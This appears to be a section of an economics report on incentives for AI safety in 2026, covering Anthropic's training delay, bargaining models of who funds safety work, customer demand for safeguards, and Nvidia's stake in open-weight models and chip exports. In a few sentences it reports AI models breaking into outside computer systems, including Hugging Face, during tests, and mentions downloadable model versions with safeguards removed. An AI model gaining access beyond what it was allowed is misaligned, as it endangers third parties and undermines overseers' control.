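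Speed seems to matter a good deal to developers in 2026. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and many customers can easily switch. But if competitors always catch up within months, being first brings only a few months of extra profit. The gain would be much larger if a lead in AI-run research grew by itself. Whether a lead can last is disputed, and the answer affects how strongly developers are tempted to cut corners.

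### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft, and that it warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

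On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

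A company as valuable as Anthropic can justify such a delay fairly easily. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace is about $7.8 billion. At a market value of $1.63 trillion, Anthropic could justify giving up all of that to reduce its chance of ruin by half a percentage point. It should lose less than that at first, because its existing models remain on sale, but the loss could grow if a rival took the lead.

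The delay therefore fits the idea that a company with a lot to lose is careful. But Anthropic also held back a model when it had very little to lose. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees, it finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Its founders' beliefs explain that choice better than its profits do, and they may explain the 2026 delay too.

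A frightening incident can make a developer more careful regardless of its profits. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, yet it paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also suspended some tests and higher-risk training after four of its models got into outside computer systems during tests.

Outsiders can't measure the delay properly because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The post treats the delay in the prospectus and the one announced in November as the same event. Amodei has acknowledged that smaller-scale work continues and will make up for part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

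METR, a non-profit research group that Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even a year in which all progress stopped for six weeks would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of it. MSCI added Anthropic to its stock indexes the same day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

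### Calling for a slower pace while selling new models

On 12 September, Amodei first called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing. Tech Trenches takes this to mean that Anthropic delays only work that outsiders can't see, while still releasing the products that bring in money.

There are more charitable explanations for the releases. Anthropic had already trained those models, so withholding them would have done little to slow its research, except by reducing the money available for it. And in a race, a developer that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, so even one that sincerely wanted everybody to slow down might keep selling. One that only claimed to want this would also keep selling, so the releases are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The delayed training run is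 better evidence, because Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on rivals delaying theirs.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects to its strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example, arguing that this encourages others to race too and that a company could set the same example from second place.

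### Bills that arrive either way

Long computing contracts make it more expensive to hold a model back. Suppose that each month a new model would bring in $1 billion and need $600 million of computing. If the developer rents computers only when it needs them, a month's delay costs it $400 million. If it has to pay for the computers anyway and has no other use for them, the delay costs $1 billion. By the formula at the start of this section, the reduction in risk must then be two and a half times as large to justify the same delay.

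Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are about as large as its annual revenue, so it is exposed to this pressure. The pressure is weaker while computing is scarce, because the company can use the capacity it frees to serve customers with older models or do safety research. It would be much stronger in a glut, when idle computers earn nothing and falling prices are already reducing margins. If the payments ever threatened to bankrupt Anthropic, its owners would, like the bank, have little left to lose, and a risky release might look like their only way to avoid bankruptcy.

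The same pressure affects how a developer enforces its rules on customers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic continues to earn money from customers it suspects of violations while it investigates them. A company with large fixed costs has a reason to investigate slowly, although there is no evidence that Anthropic does so.

### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't easily make it put profits first. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects the directors meant to form a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose legal purpose includes responsible AI development.

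This arrangement lets the founders accept a delay or take a risk that most shareholders would reject. They might take such a risk, for example, if they were convinced that a less careful rival was about to win. But if Anthropic needs more money for computing, they still have to persuade investors to provide it, and a low share price makes raising it more expensive.

The control structure is another reason researchers can't infer from Anthropic's behaviour how profits affect caution. The company's revenue, valuation, legal obligations and models all changed within a year, while its founders remained in charge. Rose had 726 annual observations of airlines and still couldn't say with confidence whether profits mattered more for small airlines than for large ones, and observing five developers for five years would provide only 25. A shock like the one in Texas would be more informative. For example,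 if a sudden fall in the price of computing hurt developers with long contracts and helped those without them, researchers could compare how much testing each group did before and after.

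## Who pays for safer models when customers get the benefit

A developer that makes its model safer helps every customer at once, but it earns back only what it can add to their fees. If that is too little to justify the safety work, customers have to do more of it themselves, each paying separately for much the same protection. How the work is split depends on the developer's bargaining power, which also affects its profits.

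### One developer and ten travel agencies

Tsoy works out the split for one developer that supplies several competing firms. They move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

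Safety work here means making training examples, such as conversations in which an assistant declines to give legal advice. Accidents become rarer as the examples accumulate, but each new example helps less than the last. A firm's own examples also suit its business better than the developer's general ones. If the developer makes n examples and a firm adds k, the firm's protection is

E = k + n^ρ

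where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's examples transfer to the firm's work. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 of the developer's examples are worth 10 of the firm's own. Accidents cost the firm L ÷ E^β. L is the loss when protection is 1, the level the model starts with, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce it.

A firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If an example costs the firm c, it aims for a protection of

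E* = (βL/c)^(1/(1+β))

and makes E* − n^ρ examples itself, or none if the developer has already supplied enough.

Suppose ten travel agencies use the model, accidents cost each of them $10 million ÷ E (so β is 1), and each example costs an agency $1,000. Each agency aims for a protection of 100, because going from 100 to 101 would cost it $1,000 and save it only $990.

The developer makes general examples more cheaply, at d = $100 each. As long as the agencies still make some examples themselves, every unit of protection it supplies saves each of them $1,000, and the developer collects a share φ (phi) of that saving through the fee. This share is its bargaining power. With m agencies and a flat fee on top of running costs, it stops adding examples when

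φ × m × c × ρ × n^(ρ−1) = d, which gives n = (φmρc/d)^(1/(1−ρ)).

The best level for the industry as a whole reflects the agencies' entire saving, so φ is 1. If the agencies would still add examples at that level, the developer's level as a share of the industry's best is φ^(1/(1−ρ)), or φ² when ρ is 0.5.

| | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.6 | Industry's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the developer makes | 225 | 900 | 2,500 |
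| As a share of the best | 9% | 36% | 100% |
| Protection these give each agency | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Examples each agency adds | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| **Total protection** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Developer's spending | $22,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| Ten agencies' spending | $850,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total spending** | **$872,000** | **$790,000** | **$750,000** |

In the first column, going from 225 examples to 2,500 would cost the developer about $228,000 and save the agencies $350,000. But the developer would collect only $105,000 of that saving, so it stops at 225. The agencies then spend the $350,000 themselves to reach the same level of safety, which costs the industry $122,000 more than if the developer had done the work.

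Charging by the token reduces the developer's safety work further. A fee per token raises an agency's cost for each sale, which puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals. If the agencies' holidays are halfway between unrelated and identical, each dollar the developer collects this way costs an agency about $1.23, so the agency agrees to pay less. The shares in the table fall from 9 to 6 per cent and from 36 to 24 per cent. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage.

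A powerful supplier could have a similar effect. If a cloud provider could claim half of what the developer gained from its customers, the developer's effective φ would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and it would do a quarter as much safety work.

### When the total changes

The developer's bargaining power affects total safety only if its customers do no safety work of their own. This can happen when the developer has many customers, because the same examples earn it a little from each one. With 100 agencies instead of ten, each with as much to lose, the developer would supply a protection level of about 114 at a φ of 0.3 and 144 at a φ of 0.6. Both are above the 100 that the agencies want, so the agencies add nothing. The same happens if the examples transfer well. With ten agencies but a ρ of 0.8, the developer would supply about 246 at a φ of 0.3 and 335 at a φ of 0.6.

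Because frontier developers have far more than 100 business customers, their bargaining power may matter most for general failures such as toxic language, where one set of examples helps nearly every customer. For mistakes about cancellation terms or drug doses, customers probably have to do much of the work themselves.

The agencies aim for a protection level of 100, which the table takes as given, but their joint profit would be highest at 50. This is because some of an agency's customers go to its rivals when it has an accident. With ten agencies and holidays halfway between unrelated and identical, rivals gain three-quarters of what the agency loses. Travellers also gain from safer and cheaper holidays, and counting their gains raises the best level to 97. Competition between agencies therefore leads to almost the right amount of safety in this example, even though it looks wasteful to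 them.

In Tsoy's extension to several developers, competition lowers a developer's profit but leaves its safety investment unchanged, though only if switching is costly for customers. A rival's offer lets each customer negotiate a lower fee but doesn't change how much more that customer will pay for extra safety. If customers can switch freely, price competition pushes fees down to running costs, and the developer can't recover any of its safety spending.

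### A safety rule that makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result. In their model, a developer and an adopter first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the product to a safety level x, and the adopter raises it to a final level s. Revenue rises in proportion to s, and each side's costs rise with the square of what it contributes. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, the simplest version is:

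- Developer's profit = δs − x²
- Adopter's profit = (1 − δ)s − (s − x)²

The table shows what happens with an even split if the law sets a minimum safety level.

| Legal minimum | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adopter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the adopter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the adopter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
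| 1.00 for the adopter | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the adopter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the adopter always adds 0.25 to safety, so if the developer does less, the final product is less safe and brings in less revenue. A legal minimum of 0.38 lets the developer do nothing and leave the adopter to do all the work needed to comply. The developer's revenue then falls by slightly less than it saves, and final safety drops by almost a quarter.

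Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the adopter alone will backfire whenever both sides get part of the revenue, even if the split is uneven. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which the two sides invest in performance as well as safety. In those simulations, rules backfired when they set the minimum just below the unregulated level and put most of the burden on the adopter.

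A strict rule for the adopter raises safety, but it leaves the adopter with no profit. Rules for both sides can leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. That could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety, although a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI. Tsoy attributes the difference from the other model to that model's simplified costs and to the fact that it does not directly model bargaining and competition between adopters.

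In Tsoy's model, adopters aim for a fixed level of protection and fill any gap the developer leaves, even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to pass on the work. In the other model, the adopter fills the gap only because the law requires it to.

Second, Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can charge for whatever the work saves the adopter. The other developer has already agreed to a fixed share of revenue, and once a rule guarantees the product's final safety, extra safety work no longer increases that revenue.

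A developer that sets its prices when it launches a model can charge for safety work it has already done. OpenAI has discussed a royalty on a future drug, which would instead fix the developer's share in advance. That arrangement is closer to the case where a weak rule backfires.

### Harm that no customer pays for

The travel agencies pay for safety because accidents cost them money. Suppose accidents also cost strangers $30 million ÷ E for each agency, three times the agency's own loss. The best level of protection would then be about 200. The agencies would still aim for 100, and the developer couldn't charge them for going further.

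Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm from accidents, even harm to the adopters' own customers. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of safety spending can be lower, because safer products sell better and more sales bring more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. If training can prevent most of the harm, the best level is higher.

The model can't cover catastrophes, because it assumes that accidents are frequent enough for losses to grow steadily with use and fall predictably with more training examples. That may be reasonable for bad advice from a chatbot, but an AI that helped someone start a pandemic might do so only once, and no customer would have seen the risk in its accounts beforehand. The damage could also exceed everything the developer and its customers own, so even the threat of losing everything would give them too little reason to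 prevent the catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Unlike Tsoy's developer, real developers have a reputation to lose. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety failures could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But developers partly share that reputation. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier model could hurt the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

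A shared reputation weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. If an accident would cost three developers $10 billion each, preventing a 10 per cent chance of it is worth $3 billion to the industry but only $1 billion to the developer that does the work. For the travel agencies the effect was the opposite, because rivals gained from an agency's accident. A developer's incentive therefore depends on whether customers frightened by an accident would move to a competitor or use less AI.

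### What each kind of customer wants

Gertz and Kilcrease give several reasons why businesses should demand more safety than consumers do. Large companies tend to be cautious and must comply with regulations. Their IT and cybersecurity departments watch how staff use new software and may notice when it behaves strangely. If an AI system disrupted an essential service, the company running that service could lose its reputation and perhaps be held liable in court. If businesses turn out to be the most profitable customers, developers might compete to show that their models are reliable and easy to understand.

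Cautious businesses may also respond by buying less AI, which would reduce the revenue that could pay for safer models. Some legal and security teams forbid AI or allow it only for low-risk tasks, and some insurers have begun to exclude it from general liability policies.

A business mainly wants protection from its own losses. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't misquote interest rates, but it has little reason to pay extra for the same model to refuse to help a stranger write malware. Gertz and Kilcrease call the benefits to national security "imperfect but nonetheless positive". The interests of businesses and the public probably overlap most on failures of control, because neither a bank nor the public wants an agent that ignores instructions. They overlap least on deliberate misuse by other customers.

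Some businesses even want fewer safeguards. For the security teams that apply to Anthropic for advanced cyber capabilities, the usual filters are a cost.

Consumers are likely to demand less safety. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that consumers may worry about a hacker stealing their own data, but less about whether their assistant makes cyberattacks easier in general. They also know much less about the product than its maker does, and experience with other online services suggests that few will read the terms.

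Governments have the broadest reasons to want safety. They need reliable systems for military work, and they would lose more in a catastrophe than any other customer. Their purchasing requirements can also become standards for private buyers. But a government may want a developer to remove safeguards, especially for military or police work, and its idea of misuse may differ from the developer's or the public's. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over these questions in spring 2026.

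Some safety measures are cheap enough that customers could pay for them even if they valued safety only a little. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards use 5 to 16 per cent of the computing a leading model takes to answer requests. Anthropic spent about 15 per cent of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so at those rates safeguards would cost it between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of revenue. Customers would have to value safety far more to cover the cost of a long delay to a new model.

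### Judging safety before buying

Customers can reward a safer model only if they can recognise one. Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but these differ between companies and are written mostly for technical readers. Independent groups such as METR also test models, mainly for researchers. Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that a business choosing between two AI products can't easily use this information to judge the risk in its own work. It may buy a riskier product than it wanted or buy nothing.

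In the worked example above, the agencies knew exactly how much each of the developer's examples would save them. If they instead noticed only half the improvement when negotiating the fee, a developer with a φ of 0.6 would collect only as much for its work as one with a φ of 0.3, and would cut its safety work from 36 to 9 per cent of the best level. Independent testing that showed agencies more of the improvement could therefore increase what developers spend on safety without giving them any more bargaining power.

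Warnings can make people more careful, at least in the short run. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows users prompts about risks during chatbot conversations. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct. When asked about chats without the tool, 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious, checking answers more closely or trusting them less. The tool had a clearer effect on how people examined individual answers than on their overall trust in chatbots. This caution may protect users, but it rewards safer developers only if users also start comparing developers.

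### Whether customers pay

The best figures on what consumers would pay concern privacy, which is only one part of safety and mostly benefits the buyer. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two invented subscription plans that differed in price and in how they handled conversations. Zou, who works at the company Profound, calculated from these choices how much a user would pay each month for three promises:

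| Promise | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in the answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value participants placed on avoiding human readers rose to $15.24. That is a large sum compared with a typical $20 subscription, but they weren't spending real money. More than 80 per cent of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Users most often gave price as their main reason for choosing a plan.

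Lack of knowledge may explain part of the gap. About 60 per cent of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, even when Zou compared people with similar levels of concern. But people who care enough to protect themselves may also be more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone else about it might have a smaller effect.

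Users' preferences can also conflict with other people's safety. Human reviewers who read suspicious conversations can catch someone planning an attack, but human review is what users would pay most to avoid. A developer that competed by promising no human review might please its customers but find it harder to detect misuse.

A reputation for trustworthiness doesn't necessarily bring in customers. Among people who ranked Anthropic's Claude against other assistants, 59 per cent trusted it more than ChatGPT and 66 per cent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of users, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT. Claude's users trusted it much more than did people who had only heard of it, which may be because using it builds trust or because people choose an assistant they already trust.

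The evidence from businesses is less direct. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, a strategy that might have succeeded even if those customers cared only about good code. Axios adds that some companies were already looking at cheaper models.

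The popularity of open-weight models on Vercel's platform also counts against the idea that businesses pay for safety. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, and Gertz and Kilcrease cite analyses that found Chinese models tend to have weaker safety standards than the best American ones. The customers may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the risk was small for their own purposes, since someone sorting invoices gains little from a model that is better at refusing to design weapons.

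Customers leaving a developer after a safety incident would be stronger evidence. Businesses left Anthropic over its outages in April 2026, but there is little sign that safety incidents have had the same effect. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to disappointing models, the data-retention terms for Fable and possibly the season. OpenAI's sales stalled the same year its models hacked Hugging Face, but people familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

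Total sales can hide individual customers' reactions. A hospital might cancel a project after an incident while a hundred software companies increase their spending. Customers may also have seen no safer alternative, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems. A better test would follow individual customers after an incident at only one developer and compare those who had a similar model available with those who didn't.

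## What hardware makers want from AI policy and model release

A developer loses money when a customer switches to a rival's model, but the chipmaker usually gets paid either way. It gains most when models are cheap, numerous and heavily used, which its largest customers don't want.

### Why a chip maker likes cheap models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky drew a rule for computer companies from this in *Strategy Letter V* (2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A company commoditises a product by getting so many firms to sell interchangeable versions that its price falls close to its cost.

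Suppose each AI answer uses 20 cents' worth of chips. The table compares a market with one developer to one where several developers sell similar models. All the figures are invented.

| | One developer | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an answer | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Answers sold | 100 million | 300 million |
| Customers pay | $100 million | $90 million |
| **Chip maker receives** | **$20 million** | **$60 million** |
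| **Developers keep** | **$80 million** | **$30 million** |

Customers spend less in total, but the chip maker's sales triple. This works only if lower prices attract many more users and the chip maker has more chips to sell. The chip maker can also gain from a shortage. If there are only enough chips for 100 million answers, developers with similar models will bid against one another for them, and the price of the chips can rise from 20 cents an answer towards the $1 that customers will pay.

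Hardware makers used the strategy long before AI. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold workstations (powerful desktop computers) and feared that its rival Sun would set the standard for the software that draws windows on the screen. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* quotes an account of how DEC paid for a free alternative, the X Window System, and worked with smaller companies to make it the standard. Workstation makers then had to compete on hardware, where DEC was strong.

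Spolsky thought hardware makers would seldom manage to turn software into a commodity, because users get attached to particular programs and won't switch even to free ones. AI models are usually easier to replace. But Spolsky also warned that software that runs on any machine makes the machines interchangeable, a risk Sun took when it promoted Java. Nvidia faces the same risk. A free model that runs equally well on Google's or Amazon's chips helps those companies too, so Nvidia gains most from free models that run best on its own chips.

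A developer can also commoditise its own product by mistake. Stability AI published its image-generation models, hoping to earn money by hosting and customising them. Gwern recounts that the gains went to almost everyone else, including the firms that rented out chips to run the models.

### Nvidia's own models and the open letter

Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. It announced a new family of models, Nemotron 4, in early December 2026. In its results for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said companies running open models on its Blackwell chips had cut their AI costs by up to a factor of ten. Customers who do this pay less for models and still buy Nvidia's hardware.

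On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open-weight models let a business use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. They say open models also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the US government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend lawful distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

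All of these requests would probably help Nvidia, because start-ups with better access to computing use more chips and distillation produces more competing models. The letter doesn't mention China, but it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign, and Tom's Hardware notes that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. However, Meta signed three months after introducing a model whose weights it didn't publish, and Microsoft signed although Anthropic pays it for computing.

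Commercial interest also doesn't predict everyone's position. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman indicated the day before the letter appeared that he didn't support a ban either, even though cheap Chinese models compete with OpenAI's. TSMC, AMD and the three big memory makers would gain from cheap models by the same reasoning as Nvidia, but none of them was among the first 25 signatories. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Nvidia wants than of what hardware makers want in general.

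### The Hugging Face deal

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive wrote that the company could make the site safer and more reliable and improve its testing of models. He promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models, continue to support other companies' chips and never require Nvidia's.

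Business Standard suggests a commercial reason for Nvidia to buy Hugging Face, which is to get closer to the developers who build on open models as its biggest customers turn to their own chips. The price is only about 18 days of Nvidia's net income. At its October gross margin, Nvidia would need about $17 billion of extra chip sales to earn it back, which is less than 4 per cent of a year's revenue at the current pace. The deal could therefore pay off even if Hugging Face never made a profit.

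The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A years-long investigation of how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other firms is also under way. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It is also discussing taking over, or increasing its stake in, Reflection AI, which develops open models and signed the letter.

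Nvidia could keep all of Huang's promises and still gain an advantage. If Hugging Face's engineers prepared each popular model for Nvidia's chips on the day of its release and for rival chips a month later, many developers would choose Nvidia without anyone requiring it. But open-weight models are easy to copy to another site, so Nvidia would risk losing users if it favoured its own chips too obviously.

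### Money that comes back as chip orders

Nvidia also supports the developers that keep their weights secret. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among others. Its investments in other companies totalled $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). It had spent $58.1 billion on such stakes in nine months, almost twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026).

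Some of this money returns to Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, the developer spends the money on computing, and $6 billion of that is spent on Nvidia's chips. With a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia makes $4.5 billion on the chips. It breaks even if the shares are worth only $5.5 billion, whereas an ordinary investor needs them to be worth $10 billion. Nvidia can therefore afford to offer developers better terms than other investors can.

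Critics call this circular financing and suspect Nvidia of paying for its own demand. The criticism is less persuasive while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another buyer and made the $4.5 billion anyway. The sums are also too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Even if all $58.1 billion had come back as orders, it would have been less than 28 per cent of revenue over the nine months.

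In a glut, the investments would matter much more, both as a way to keep orders coming and as a source of losses. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in its customers. Nvidia has also discussed guaranteeing up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project, according to a report cited in Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals*. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper for OpenAI, but Nvidia loses money if the debt goes unpaid.

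Axios cites the research firm PitchBook's view that Nvidia funds several developers because it doesn't care which of them wins as long as they all buy its chips. A single dominant developer could bargain hard and would need enough chips to justify designing its own. OpenAI already has its own chip for answering requests, though it still trains its models on Nvidia's. Competition also increases total spending on training. If a frontier model takes $10 billion of computing to train, one developer serving the whole market pays that once, while four rivals would each pay it and end up with similar models.

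More well-funded developers could make the race faster and, as in most versions of the mathematical model described earlier, riskier. But while chips are scarce, money for one developer mostly takes computing away from others, and the overall pace depends on how quickly factories can expand. Nvidia is trying to speed up that expansion too. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that Nvidia's suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" to build more, and that she considered this a very good use of the company's money.

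An investor with stakes in several competitors might instead want them to compete less. Jing, who worked on a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the AI industry, also warns that Nvidia could favour the developers it partly owns when it allocates scarce chips, though she found no public evidence that it has done so. Selling chips appears to matter far more to Nvidia than its shareholdings do. Its accounts for the quarter to October record a $1.8 billion gain on its shareholdings and an operating profit of $77.5 billion.

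Nvidia's two policies can still conflict. It wants models to be cheap, but free models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and Nvidia needs these two companies, its largest customers, to earn enough to pay for the data centres they have ordered.

### Selling chips to China

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told members of the House of Representatives that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry (Head Topics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*, 2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits. In his written testimony to the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he proposed that the world's AI run on American technology and that America get the best chips first and in the largest numbers.

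Huang's lobbying helped persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia back into the Chinese market in 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The U.S. government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But China restricted purchases of the H200, the most powerful chip Nvidia was allowed to sell there, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping it.

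The Chinese market is large but hardly vital to Nvidia. Customers with headquarters in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 per cent, of its revenue in the quarter to July. Huang said in 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion, about 11 per cent of Nvidia's current annual sales. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it can't sell to China.

Nvidia may have more to fear from Chinese chip makers in the long run. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. If they had to design those models for Chinese chips, anyone who downloaded one would have a reason to buy Chinese chips too, and free models would help Nvidia's competitors instead of Nvidia. Keeping China dependent on American technology, as Huang advocates, would therefore also protect Nvidia's market.

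He could still be right. Selling chips to China could slow its chip industry's growth while speeding up its work on AI models, including military ones. Whether the sales make America safer depends on which effect is larger, and above all on how soon China could make comparable chips without the sales.

Nvidia's record on enforcement has hurt Huang's credibility. US authorities have investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened on his behalf, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models, according to people cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

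At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That does not establish how hard Nvidia looked for diversion. A seller earns money on every chip and bears little of the harm if one ends up with a foreign army, so it has little incentive to investigate its customers until the government threatens to punish it. After hearing from Nvidia's top lawyer, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia has now created a chief compliance officer post and a board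 committee on export controls.

### Which safety rules a chip maker can live with

Huang says both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. The open letter's signatories also support testing, but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That approach works for frequent failures, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice, but works badly for a catastrophe, because the protections would come too late to prevent it.

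Some safety rules would increase chip sales, because filters and automated tests need computing power. Rules that delayed training or stopped developers from publishing weights would reduce them. A chip maker guided only by profit should therefore accept testing and oppose limits on release, which is roughly Nvidia's position. Someone who thinks openness makes AI safer could hold the same position, so Nvidia's statements alone aren't enough to determine its motive.

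### What open weights do for safety

The signatories' best argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Security teams can also use open models to find weaknesses in their own systems, even if Anthropic or OpenAI refuses them access to its most capable models. If hospitals and power companies rely on the same two or three developers, one failure could affect many of them at once.

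The signatories admit that developers can't control weights they have published. Tom's Hardware points out that anyone who rents enough computing power can go to Hugging Face and download a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with its safeguards removed. Once Nvidia owns the site, it could take down such a model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

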